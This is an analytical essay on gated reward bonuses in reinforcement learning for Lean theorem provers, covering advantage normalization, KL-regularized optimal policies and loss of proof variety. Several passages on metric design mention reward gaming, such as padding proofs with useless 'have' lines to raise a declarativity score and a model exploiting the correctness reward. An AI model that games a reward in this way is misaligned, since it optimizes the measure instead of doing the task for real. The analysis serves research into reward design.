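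In a real network, the effect also depends on what the proofs have in common. Reinforcing a short proof may also raise the probability of a long proof that opens with the same tactics, but a long proof in a different style is more likely to lose probability.

Clamping doesn't restore the influence of β either. If GRPO still divides by each group's standard deviation, then in a group where every proof is accepted and half are short, the short proofs have an advantage of +1 at any positive β. The long proofs' advantage is clamped to 0, so training on that theorem only teaches the model to imitate the short proofs.

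### Skipping groups without a failure

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, trains only on groups that contain at least one success and one failure. Ji and colleagues use it to train their Lean prover, with 24 attempts per theorem. This filter removes no information when the reward is the verdict alone, but with a gated bonus it removes exactly the groups in which β cancels.

The filter must count verdicts, as Ji and colleagues' formula does, because a filter that checks for identical rewards would keep an all-accepted group whenever its bonuses differ. Gu and colleagues omit attempts with zero advantage, so most attempts in such a group would also remain.

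Long accepted proofs in mixed groups can still have negative advantages if β is large. At β = 1, a group with 14 successes in 16 attempts passes the filter, but its long proofs have an advantage of −0.46. Using the filter and keeping β at or below 1/(G − 2) prevents this. For groups of 24, the limit is about 0.045.

The drawback is that the bonus no longer affects theorems the model proves every time, where favoring shorter proofs would reduce the success rate least. On the remaining theorems, such a small β has only a mild effect. The filter also distorts the baseline. A theorem that the model proves 2 percent of the time enters training only when at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, so the group's success rate is at least 6.25 percent. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that correct answers to problems with a success rate below one half therefore get too little credit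 on average. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

### Normalizing the rewards separately

The method of Liu and colleagues, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. For a prover, the two rewards would be the verdict V and the gated bonus Vb, with a weight w on the second:

A = (V − mean of V)/(standard deviation of V) + w × (Vb − mean of Vb)/(standard deviation of Vb).

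When every attempt succeeds, the first term is 0 and the second is w times the normalized bonus. With w = 0.1 and an even split, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, so w still scales the bonus's effect. A final normalization over the whole batch rescales the advantages for all theorems equally. But normalizing within a group still removes the spread of b, so a difference of two tokens can count as much as a difference of fifty.

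Separate normalization doesn't prevent the change of sign. For a long accepted proof, with p and q as before, the formula gives

A = √((1 − p)/p) − w√(pq/(1 − pq)).

At w = 1, this is negative when p > 1/(1 + q), the same threshold as for ordinary GRPO at β = 1. Lowering w raises the threshold slightly more than lowering β does under GRPO. With q = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.85 at w = 0.5, compared with 0.80 for GRPO at β = 0.5.

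Liu and colleagues tested a gated length reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics in natural language. A correct answer earned an extra 1 if it stayed within 4,000 tokens. The model's accuracy on AIME problems was 55.4 percent before training, 53.3 percent after ordinary GRPO, and 57.7 percent after GDPO. With GDPO, 12.3 percent of answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 29.2 percent with GRPO. Both methods weighted the two rewards equally, so the threshold for negative advantages was the same. GDPO's improvement must have come from something else, such as the relative size of the updates.

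*Two is better than one* (2026) also found that adding rewards before normalizing lowered accuracy. It trained a model without reference answers, using agreement between answers as one reward and the model's confidence as the other. Adding them first gave the confidence reward about ten times as much influence on the update as the agreement reward. A bonus between 0 and 1 with a modest β is less likely to dominate the update in mixed groups.

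### Comparing accepted proofs only with each other

DRPO, a method by Li, Chen and colleagues, is designed so that correct answers never receive a negative signal. It gives each correct answer a positive weight proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is a length reward that is higher for shorter answers, and scales the weights to average 1 among the correct answers. Training raises the likelihood of correct answers according to these weights and separately lowers the likelihood of wrong ones.

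In their six-answer example, the correct answers have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. With a maximum length of 8,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, their weights would be about 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. The longest answer contributes little, but training never directly lowers its probability. The parameter λ also still has an effect when every answer is correct, because the ratio between two weights depends on the actual difference in length. As with clamping, long answers can still lose probability to the short ones that training reinforces more strongly.

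On a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with the same method without a length reward, DRPO cut the average answer from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lowered average accuracy by 2.6 percent. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut the average from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and lowered accuracy by 7.1 percent. But DRPO replaces GRPO's whole training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the signals for correct answers positive. A direct test would be to train a prover twice with the same gated bonus, once with clamping and once without, and compare how many theorems it proves.

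## Effects on exploration and on the number of theorems solved

Until the prover finds an accepted proof of a theorem, a gated bonus gives it no guidance on that theorem. Afterwards, the bonus favors some successful proofs over others, and what the prover learns from this carries over to theorems it hasn't proved yet.

### Before the first accepted proof

When every attempt at a theorem fails, all gated rewards are 0 and the theorem contributes nothing to the update, even if one attempt was a single step from a proof. A prover that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts on average to find its first proof, with or without the auxiliary reward. If its attempts are sampled in groups of 16, about 98 percent of the groups contain no success.

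An ungated bonus does distinguish between these failures, but it favors the shortest, and β cancels under GRPO just as it does when all attempts succeed. If the prover succeeds on 2 percent of its attempts at a theorem, 72 percent of groups of 16 contain no success, and updates from those groups would train the prover to write shorter failed attempts. Keeping β below 1 doesn't prevent this, but the gate does, as does a filter that drops groups without a success.

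Until the model has proved a theorem, guidance on it has to come from something other than the gated bonus. Ji and colleagues suggest adding hints to the prompt, such as subgoals or part of a proof, so that the model only has to complete the rest. The bonus can still indirectly affect the model's attempts at an unproved theorem, because the same network writes the proofs of all theorems.

### Tests of gated against ungated bonuses

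In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, the gated length reward did better than the ungated one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five sets of problems.

| Answers that earn the length reward | Weight on length | Weight on correctness | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Correct only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
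| All | 1.0 | 0.9 | 60.2% | 4,658 |
| Correct only | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60.3% | 4,482 |
| Correct only | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62.4% | 4,547 |

With equal weights, the gated reward made answers 42 percent shorter and raised accuracy by 3.1 points. Surprisingly, rewarding every answer for brevity produced longer answers than using no brevity reward.

The last two rows make this result hard to interpret. Both runs used the gated reward with different weights, and both produced answers almost as long as the ungated run's. One also had practically the same accuracy as the ungated run. The paper attributes the long answers to the model exploiting the correctness reward, but if changing the weights can undo the whole benefit of the gate, a single run of each version provides little evidence about the gate itself.

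The set-up also puts the ungated reward at a disadvantage. Nine of the 12 answers in each group come from cutting off the model's reasoning early and making it answer at once. This produces many short answers, some of them wrong, that an ordinary prover wouldn't generate. The length weight is also high. With the published settings, the longest correct answer in a group gets 1.05, while the shortest wrong answer could get 1.29 if the ungated version applied the same formula to all answers. The experiment therefore compares a gated bonus with an ungated one large enough to outweigh correctness, and doesn't show how an ungated bonus with a small β would compare.

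In a related experiment with computer programs, *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a quite different bonus, for reasoning. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about a problem and then writes code. A program that passes every test earns 1, and a separate model scores the reasoning between 0 and 1. The gate adds this score only when the program is correct. Fan and colleagues warn that without the gate, the model could raise its reasoning score without writing better code. Their formula weights the two rewards equally, so a failing program with perfect reasoning would then earn as much as a correct program whose reasoning scored 0.

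In the main results, the average score over four families of coding tests was 50.4 percent before training, 54.9 percent after training with rewards for correctness and format alone, and 58.5 percent when the gated bonus was added. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems in three grades of difficulty, adding the bonus raised the score from 58.5 to 68.3 percent on the easy problems and from 15.1 to 20.8 percent on the medium ones. The score on the hard problems stayed at 9.7 percent.

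A gated bonus can accompany a higher success rate, at least when it rewards something that helps to solve other problems. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the model trained with the bonus accounts for negative inputs when testing for perfect squares, while the model trained without it does not and fails the stricter tests. Rewarding short proofs may not teach a model anything comparable. The scorer was also far from reliable. In a purpose-built test, it identified the better of two pieces of reasoning in only 62.6 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent.

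### When a style spreads from easy theorems to hard ones

Suppose half of a prover's attempts use the structured style from the running example and half use the one-line call. On easy theorems, both always pass. On one hard theorem, the structured proof passes 2 percent of the time and the one-line call never passes. Each attempt on that theorem therefore has a 1 percent chance of success, so 32 attempts find at least one proof about 28 percent of the time.

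A brevity bonus on the easy theorems then trains the prover to write the call 95 percent of the time, on every theorem. It still proves the easy theorems every time, but its success probability on the hard theorem falls to 0.1 percent, so 32 attempts find a proof only about 3 percent of the time.

A success on the hard theorem would reinforce the structured style and partly reverse the shift, but these successes become rarer as the shift continues. The share of groups of 16 that contain one falls from 15 percent before the shift to 1.6 percent after it.

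Pass@k can fall even when the success rate of single attempts doesn't. Suppose the call can prove half of a set of theorems and the structured style can prove the other half, each with a 20 percent chance per attempt, and the model's choice of style doesn't depend on the theorem. Any mix of the two styles then succeeds on 10 percent of attempts. With an even mix, each theorem has a 10 percent chance per attempt, and 32 attempts prove about 97 percent of the set. With calls alone, 32 attempts prove nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so pass@32 is about 50 percent.

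With the verdict as the only reward, all these mixes earn the same expected reward. Any positive β favors writing only calls, and pass@32 then drops by almost half. The bound p ≥ P*/(1 + β) doesn't rule this out, because p hasn't changed. A perfect lexicographic algorithm would make the same choice. The bound and the algorithm both protect the success rate of a single attempt, but researchers usually judge a prover by what it can prove in many attempts.

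Brevity can also help a prover solve more theorems, partly because models work under length limits. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly about mathematics, using a length reward for correct answers only. Before training, its answers to AIME problems averaged 9,200 tokens under a limit of 10,000, so many of them must have hit the limit. Training cut the average to 6,700 tokens and raised accuracy from 27.6 to 45.5 percent. The method also deletes unimportant reasoning steps and trains on the shortened versions, so the length reward accounts for only part of the improvement. In an early trial for the same paper, simply favoring shorter answers sharply reduced both length and accuracy.

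Training on shorter proofs may help too. In Gu and colleagues' preliminary experiment, a model fine-tuned on shortened proofs did 2 percent better on MiniF2F than one fine-tuned on the original versions. The model imitated finished proofs rather than receiving a bonus during reinforcement learning, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a preference for short proofs must reduce the number of theorems a prover solves.

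### Three gated bonuses on a Lean prover

Ji and colleagues tested gated bonuses directly on a Lean prover, in an appendix to their main work. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages if the proof fails, and revises it once. The reward is

- R_failed, if Lean rejects the proof
- R_success + λ₁ × tactic count + λ₂ × automation + λ₃ × state change, if Lean accepts it.

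The appendix reports one run for each bonus, with that bonus's weight set to 1. The MiniF2F test set has 244 problems, and the model had 32 attempts at each.

| Reward | Share proved | Approximate number proved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.1% | 154 |
| Verdict only | 68.4% | 167 |
| Verdict and tactic count | 69.2% | 169 |
| Verdict and automation | 68.0% | 166 |
| Verdict and state change | 67.2% | 164 |

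Compared with the verdict alone, the bonuses changed the result by about +2, −1 and −3 problems. The table gives no error bars, but Ji and colleagues quote standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for other provers at 32 attempts. If their model varies as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 point, before counting variation from repeating the training. The gain of 2 problems (0.8 points) is then about what chance would produce, and the loss of 3 (1.2 points) is not far outside that range. The score of the model trained on the verdict alone also rose to 69.2 percent when it could revise its proofs three times instead of once.

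The bonuses themselves differ from their descriptions in ways that matter more than these small differences.

Ji and colleagues say that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but their printed formula sets the bonus equal to the number of tactics, so with a positive weight, longer proofs earn more. The count also has no upper limit, so at a weight of 1 the bonus can be much larger than the reward for success. Suppose that reward is 1, and that in a group of 24 attempts, 12 fail and earn 0, six succeed with 3 tactics and six succeed with 30. The short proofs earn 4 each and the long ones 31, and the group mean is 8.75. The short proofs therefore have an advantage of −0.37, even though half the group failed.

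Reversing the sign wouldn't fix the formula, because a 3-tactic proof would then earn 1 − 3 = −2, less than a failure, and the prover would learn to avoid proving theorems. Since the trained model did well, the training code either rewarded longer proofs or scaled the count in a way the formula omits. Unless the code rewarded shorter proofs, the two extra problems aren't evidence that a brevity bonus helps.

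The automation bonus is the average power value of a proof's tactics, taken from a predefined table that ranks tactics such as `ring`, `simp` and `linarith` as powerful. In the running example, the single call to `nlinarith` would presumably score high, while the structured proof's `have` steps would lower its average. The bonus therefore pushes the prover toward the heavy automation that Gu and colleagues complain about in machine-written proofs, and toward the style that may fail on harder theorems.

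**State change.** For each tactic, the bonus compares the number of open goals before and after:

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before).

A tactic that closes the only open goal earns 1. One that splits the goal in two would score 1 − 2 = −1, which the formula raises to 0. A tactic that rewrites the goal without closing it also earns 0. In a sample proof from Ji and colleagues, `intro` introduces a variable, `rw` rewrites the goal and `ring` closes it, so only `ring` earns a reward.

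How strongly this discourages splitting depends on how the code combines the scores, which the formula doesn't specify. Suppose a proof splits its goal in two and closes the halves one after the other, so its tactics earn 0, 0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their sum is 1.5, while a proof that closes the goal in one step gets 1 either way. Summing the scores would therefore favor the longer proof. If the code averages them, the bonus discourages breaking a theorem into subgoals, which Ji and colleagues describe as an efficient way to solve complex formal problems. This bonus had the lowest score of the three, though by only two problems.

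### How reinforcement learning narrowed a proof simplifier

The proof simplifier of Gu and colleagues provides evidence on variety. They trained it with two rounds of expert iteration, which imitates the best verified shortenings, and then continued training from the same checkpoint in different ways. The following table gives the average reduction in proof length for a single attempt and for the best of 32.

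| Training | MiniF2F, one attempt | MiniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Third round of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

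Reinforcement learning improved single attempts far more than another round of expert iteration did. Its best-of-32 results were lower on both sets, and Gu and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in diversity. Comparing reinforcement learning with its own starting checkpoint gives a milder picture on MiniF2F, where the best-of-32 result rose by 0.3 points. On PutnamBench it fell by 3.6 points, so the model lost some shortenings that it could find before. (The reinforcement learning figures are smoothed over training, so a difference of a few tenths means little.)

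Reinforcement learning and expert iteration favor different edits because expert iteration discards failed candidates. Suppose one edit always removes 30 percent of a proof, and a riskier one removes 80 percent but works only one time in four. Their expected rewards are 0.30 and 0.20, so reinforcement learning favors the safer edit. But the best of four attempts at the riskier edit removes about 55 percent on average, so expert iteration keeps more of the risky edits that succeed over 32 attempts.

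The difference between the two test sets is consistent with the concern that styles spread from easy theorems to hard ones. PutnamBench proofs are on average four times as long as those in the training data, and Gu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch made progress there less steady. When they ran reinforcement learning on the test proofs themselves, the best-of-32 result on PutnamBench was 24.2 percent, close to the starting value. The narrowing seems to hurt performance less when the model trains on the problems it is tested on.

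These figures measure the variety of shortenings, though, not the number of theorems solved. A simplifier that stops making bold edits still returns a proof, although a longer one, whereas a prover that stops using a certain style of proof may not find a proof at all.

### Narrowing without any bonus

A prover can lose variety even when the verdict is its only reward. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary-language mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. With groups of eight sampled answers per problem, single-attempt accuracy averaged over six test sets rose from 10.9 to 37.3 percent, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 70.5 to 64.1 percent. Any study that finds narrowing under a gated bonus therefore has to subtract the narrowing that the verdict reward would have caused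 by itself.

Their explanation starts from the small number of attempts in a group. Let p be the model's success probability on a problem, and let τ be the part of p that comes from some rare kind of correct answer. An update can miss the rare kind and still change the model. With G attempts, the probability of this is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G.

The first term is the chance that no attempt is of the rare kind. The other two remove the groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, since these cause no update when the verdict is the only reward. With p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the result is 48 percent for groups of two, 84 percent for groups of eight and 52 percent for groups of 32. It is highest for groups of eight because very small groups often cause no update and large ones often include an attempt of the rare kind.

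The training runs showed a similar pattern. Pass@256 was 75.0 percent with groups of two, 64.1 percent with groups of eight and 70.1 percent with groups of 32. However, a lower learning rate also raised pass@256 for groups of eight to 69.2 percent, without lowering the single-attempt success rate. Large update steps may therefore cause much of the narrowing.

With a gated bonus, a group in which Lean accepts every attempt causes an update if the bonuses differ, so the formula no longer subtracts the term (p − τ)^G. For an easy theorem with p = 0.95 and τ = 0.02, a group of eight misses the rare style and still changes the model 29 percent of the time under the verdict alone, and 85 percent of the time with the bonus. Fan and colleagues count these extra updates as an advantage of their gated reward, because the model keeps learning from problems it always solves. If the bonus rewards brevity,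 the updates also give the prover more chances to lose a long but useful style.

This is only a calculation, and no experiment here isolates the effect. Isolating it would take at least three training runs from the same starting prover, with the same group size and learning rate. One would use the verdict alone, another would add a brevity bonus, and a third would replace the bonus with a random score for accepted proofs. The third run is needed because GRPO amplifies even meaningless differences between accepted proofs. Researchers would compare the runs on hard theorems, with several hundred attempts per theorem. Ji and colleagues include the first two runs but stop at 32 attempts. Gu and colleagues have no run that rewards every valid shortening equally, and Plyusov and colleagues use neither a bonus nor a Lean prover.

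### Saving the bonus for problems the model has mastered

Some developers delay the bonus until the model is reliable. In *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Song and Zheng (2025) first train a model on ordinary-language mathematics for accuracy alone. In a shorter second stage, they add a bonus for shorter answers, but only when every answer in the group is correct.

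With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves half the time would earn the bonus in only 0.4 percent of groups. That share rises to 43 percent when the model's success rate is 90 percent, and to 92 percent when it is 99 percent. The pressure toward brevity therefore grows gradually as the model masters a problem. The average score over five sets of competition problems was 55.3 percent after the first stage and 56.1 percent after the second. Song and Zheng don't report a comparison with an ordinary gate on individual answers in these results, so the stricter rule may not be why accuracy held up.

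This rule would protect a prover's long proofs of theorems that it can prove only some of the time, but it wouldn't stop a style from spreading. In the example with the hard theorem, the prover learned from easy theorems to write calls. Both styles always passed on those theorems, and the stricter rule still gives the bonus in such groups.

Plyusov and colleagues instead weaken the updates from such groups. They multiply every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct attempts and γ is usually 0.5. A group of 16 with four successes keeps 87 percent of its usual influence, one with 14 successes keeps 35 percent, and one with 16 keeps none. With groups of eight and no bonus, this weighting raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 percent and single-attempt accuracy from 37.3 to 38.6 percent.

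Combined with a gated bonus, this weighting would give the prover little incentive to shorten proofs of theorems it nearly always proves, although those are the theorems it is least likely to stop solving if it tries shorter proofs. A trainer who combines the two should also calculate s from the verdicts, because the published formula derives s from the mean reward. A bonus can push that mean above 1, which would make the square root of 1 − s undefined.

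## Which of several correct proofs the bonus selects

When a prover can already prove a theorem in several ways, a gated bonus mainly affects which proof it writes. The size of this effect is easiest to calculate when training penalizes the prover, with weight κ, for moving away from a reference policy that writes output y with probability π₀(y).

### How far the mix of proofs shifts

Training of this kind maximizes

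expected reward − κ × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the trained policy and KL(π, π₀), the KL divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

The proof of the optimum given by Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, is short. Define a policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/κ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = κ log Z + κ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)). Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

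κ log Z − κ × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of 0 only when π = π*, so the optimum is π*. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and that research on fine-tuning largely rediscovered it.

In the ratio between two accepted proofs y and y′, the constant Z cancels:

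π*(y)/π*(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′) × exp((R(y) − R(y′))/κ).

When the verdict is the only reward, both proofs receive 1, so the ratio equals its value in the reference policy. With the gated reward, their rewards differ by β(b − b′), which multiplies that ratio by exp(β(b − b′)/κ).

Suppose in the running example the reference policy writes one accepted one-line call (b = 1) for every nine accepted structured proofs (b = 0). With β = 0.1 and κ = 0.02, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, so the ratio changes from 1:9 to 148:9. One-line calls rise from 10 to 94 percent of accepted proofs, although the bonus adds only a tenth as much reward as the verdict.

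| β | κ | Factor | Share of one-line calls among accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.65 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

Only the ratio β/κ matters here, so a trainer can't judge whether a bonus is small from β alone. The last row uses the κ from Arora and Zanette, where even a 1 percent bonus almost eliminates the structured proof.

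The size of the difference in bonus also matters. If each token removes 0.01 of the bonus, then at β = 0.1 and κ = 0.02 a proof two tokens shorter gains a factor of 1.11, and one fifty tokens shorter gains a factor of 12. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hide this difference.

π* only reweights the reference policy, so a trainer can estimate the shift before training by sampling proofs from the reference model, checking them in Lean and weighting each one by exp(R/κ). *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) describes using the same kind of sampling to estimate the highest achievable value of the objective. The estimate becomes unreliable when β/κ is large, because a few high-bonus proofs then carry nearly all the weight.

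A trained prover may end up far from π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that GRPO and similar methods only approximate the objective. A network may also be unable to represent π*, and can then at best minimize KL(π, π*). Dymetman shows that this minimization can narrow the mix of proofs even when the verdict is the only reward. In his toy example with three valid outputs, one candidate policy produces valid output 93 percent of the time and nearly preserves the reference ratios. Another does so 98 percent of the time but writes a single output in 88 percent of attempts. With his numbers, the second policy scores better on the objective once κ is below about 0.064.

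Some trainers drop the penalty, as Gu and colleagues did for their proof simplifier. Without it, the optimal policy under a gated bonus produces only the proofs with the highest bonus, however small β is.

### Why a bonus protects success better than a penalty

The same formula gives the odds of success, p/(1 − p). Rejected outputs have R = 0 and keep their weight, so the odds under π* are

(odds under π₀) × exp(1/κ) × (mean of exp(βb/κ) over the reference policy's accepted proofs).

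The last factor is the effect of the bonus. Since b is never negative, this factor is at least 1, so the odds are never lower than under the verdict alone. The penalty form V(1 − βc) replaces this factor with exp(−βc/κ), which is below 1 when c > 0.

When c = 1 − b, the penalty form gives every accepted proof exactly β less reward than the bonus form does. The relative probabilities of accepted proofs are therefore the same under both forms, but the penalty makes the odds of success lower by a factor of exp(β/κ). Suppose again that the reference policy succeeds 1 percent of the time, with κ = 0.1 and the same 1:9 mix. At β = 0.5, the bonus raises the optimal policy's success rate from 99.6 to 99.97 percent, while the penalty lowers it to 95.9 percent. Under either form, 94 percent of the accepted proofs are one-line calls.

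This guarantee assumes that training can adjust the probability of each output separately. If the prover can't distinguish the theorems on which the call will fail, the bonus can still lower the prover's success rate, as it did without a reference policy.

### Short proofs that are slow to check

Whether a move from 10 to 94 percent is desirable depends on what b measures. Gu and colleagues count the tokens produced by a tokenizer made for Lean, which ignores comments and line breaks and counts long and short names the same. A bonus based on this count therefore neither rewards nor penalizes helpful comments and descriptive names. The one-line call in the running example has 9 tokens and the structured proof about 50, but the count doesn't reflect how long `nlinarith` has to search.

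Gu and colleagues found that shortening a proof usually made it faster. They timed each proof before and after repeated shortening, excluding library loading time. Of 194 MiniF2F proofs, 114 gained more than 10 percent in speed and 56 gained more than 50 percent. Of 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 gained more than 10 percent and 22 gained more than 50 percent. Much of the gain came from removing tactics that did nothing useful. Several shortened proofs, however, were much slower, usually because a brute-force check of many cases had replaced a faster argument.

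Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, give a clear example from MiniF2F. Four natural numbers have the product 8! and satisfy

ab + a + b = 524, bc + b + c = 146, cd + c + d = 104,

and the goal is a − d = 10. The short proof shows that b is at most 525 and then runs heavy automation on every possible value. The long proof adds 1 to both sides of each equation, so that the first becomes (a + 1)(b + 1) = 525 and the others factor in the same way. Common divisors then help to determine all four numbers. This proof takes more than 130 lines but compiles over 20 times faster. A brevity bonus would favor the brute-force version, at least until a time limit caused Lean to reject it.

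Lu and colleagues also timed Gu and colleagues' shortened proofs. On MiniF2F, the shortened proofs were 0.97 seconds faster on average, but the average relative change was a 12.9 percent slowdown. Both figures can be true because a few extreme cases can strongly affect an average of relative changes. A proof that takes ten times as long counts as a 900 percent slowdown, which cancels the gain from 18 proofs that take half as long. On PutnamBench, the shortened proofs were faster on both measures, by an average of 8.2 seconds and 21.1 percent.

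The choice of measure had an even larger effect in Lu and colleagues' own system, which gives a general-purpose language model advice from a collection of refactoring strategies. When the system selected strategies only for their relevance to the proof, the rewritten MiniF2F proofs took on average 104 percent longer to compile. When it ranked strategies by how much compile time they had saved elsewhere, the proofs compiled 30 percent faster.

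Gu and colleagues kept the model they had trained to shorten proofs but, at each step, chose the candidate that needed the fewest heartbeats instead of the shortest one. This raised the number of MiniF2F proofs with speedups above 10 percent from 114 to 138, and the number above 50 percent from 56 to 81. The proofs were slightly longer than before. The slow replacements disappeared, as expected from a rule that keeps the original unless a candidate needs fewer heartbeats.

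Gu and colleagues selected proofs at inference and did not run reinforcement learning on heartbeats, so the result doesn't show how a heartbeat bonus would affect a prover. Lu and colleagues call the setup a mismatch, because the model learned to propose short proofs and the selection rule then favored proofs that used few heartbeats. Their time-ranked system reached a lower average on MiniF2F, 9,200 heartbeats against 10,400, but it also used a much more capable model, so the mismatch may not explain the difference.

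Neither length nor heartbeats measures whether a proof will still compile after Lean and its libraries are updated. Lu and colleagues tested proofs on a version of Lean ten releases newer than the one they were written for. On MiniF2F, 161 of Gu and colleagues' 194 shortened proofs still worked, compared with 140 of the long originals. On PutnamBench, more of the originals still worked, 52 compared with 42 of the 75 shortened proofs.

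### Length against visible structure

Some readers would rather have a proof that states its intermediate results. Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues (2025), in *ImProver*, compare this preference with brevity. Their system uses GPT-4o to rewrite existing Lean proofs, with the goals after each tactic added as comments and Lean's error messages as feedback. It can pursue several metrics:

- Length is the number of tactic invocations.
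- Declarativity is the share of tactics that are `have` statements with an explicit claim, like `h1` and `h2` in the running example.
- The mixed metric subtracts 1 for every tactic and adds 5 for every such `have`, so each one pays for four other tactics.

These metrics disagree about the running example.

| Measure | One-line call | Structured proof | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean tokens | 9 | about 50 | One-line call |
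| Tactic invocations | 1 | 4 | One-line call |
| Declarativity | 0% | 50% | Structured proof |
| Mixed metric | −1 | 6 | Structured proof |

If the bonus rewarded declarativity, with β = 0.1 and κ = 0.02, training would shift the mix from 1:9 to about 1:110. The brevity bonus shifts it in the opposite direction.

Averaged over textbook, competition and mathlib theorems, ImProver cut the number of tactics by 21.0 percent when it optimized length, compared with 3.7 percent for GPT-4o without the added help. When it optimized declarativity, it raised declarativity by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for GPT-4o. These averages are in different units, but the share of theorems with any improvement can be compared directly, and it was 35 percent for length and 25 percent for declarativity. This suggests that adding structure is harder than shortening a proof. On mathlib theorems alone,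 both shares were about 12 percent. Mathlib's maintainers already demand revisions before they accept a proof, so there may be less left to improve.

A low tactic count can also be misleading, because one tactic can contain many steps. ImProver's first example is a lemma from a 2022 IMO problem, whose proof it reduces from 12 tactics to 6. The original states that x = w, proves it with three tactics, and then uses the equation to rewrite the goal. The new version puts the whole argument inside the rewriting command:

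```lean
rw [h1u' _ ((h2 _ _).mpr h1e)]
```

The logical step is still there, but the reader no longer sees the equation x = w. A single `rw` can also apply a long list of equations, and the symbol `<;>` runs the next tactic on every goal that the previous one leaves. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) includes a rewritten proof that joins a chain of automated tactics with `<;>`. A token count is harder to lower by packing, since it includes the expression inside `rw` and each `<;>` adds a token, but it does not guard against a short call to heavy automation.

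Declarativity has the opposite weakness. Adding nine useless lines such as `have h : 0 = 0 := rfl` to the one-line call would raise its score from 0 to 90 percent, above that of the structured proof. Under the mixed metric, each useless line adds 4 points, without limit. The kernel accepts these lines, so the gate doesn't filter out the padded proofs. Ahuja and colleagues warn of such degenerate solutions and try to avoid them by showing the model human-written examples instead of only asking it to maximize a score. Reinforcement learning on declarativity would directly reward a prover for adding the useless lines.

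*ImProver 2* trains a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse rewrites. One of its metrics is the number of outside lemmas a proof names. This metric misses the facts that tactics such as `simp` and `omega` use internally, so a proof can appear self-contained while relying on much of the library. The paper describes its metrics as proxies and includes no study of what maintainers prefer.

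The metric also affects how many theorems get a rewrite that compiles. After two rounds of training to name fewer lemmas, the share of theorems with a compiling rewrite fell from 75 to 46 percent, while the share with an improved rewrite rose from 3.7 to 10.6 percent. Training to use fewer tactics raised the first share from 62 to 68 percent and the second from 6.2 to 13.1 percent.

### The case for training on shorter proofs

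Even an imperfect length measure may be worth rewarding if shorter proofs make better training examples. Gu and colleagues' 2 percent gain on MiniF2F from fine-tuning on shortened proofs supports this. They compared a dataset of proofs written by another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, with a simplified version of the same proofs, which reduced the mean length from 147 tokens to 85.

The long proofs also caused occasional jumps in the training loss, which Gu and colleagues attribute to batches that were hard to learn from. Lowering the learning rate reduced these jumps but did not improve accuracy, so unstable training probably doesn't explain the gap. But the gap is small, about five of the 244 test problems if the 2 percent means percentage points.

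Ahuja and colleagues suggest a reason to prefer structure instead. In one promising method, a model outlines a proof and automated tools fill in the steps, and the model needs structured proofs as examples to learn to write outlines. Neither ImProver paper tests whether training on rewritten proofs makes a better prover. A useful experiment would fine-tune separate copies of the same model on short, declarative and unedited versions of the same proofs.

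### Simplifying proofs after the prover has found them

A trainer can reward the prover only for accepted proofs and let a separate system improve them afterwards. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a model proposes replacements for an existing proof, a checker outside the model's control tests them, and the system keeps the best verified proof found so far. A final stage tries a fixed set of automatic edits on that proof.

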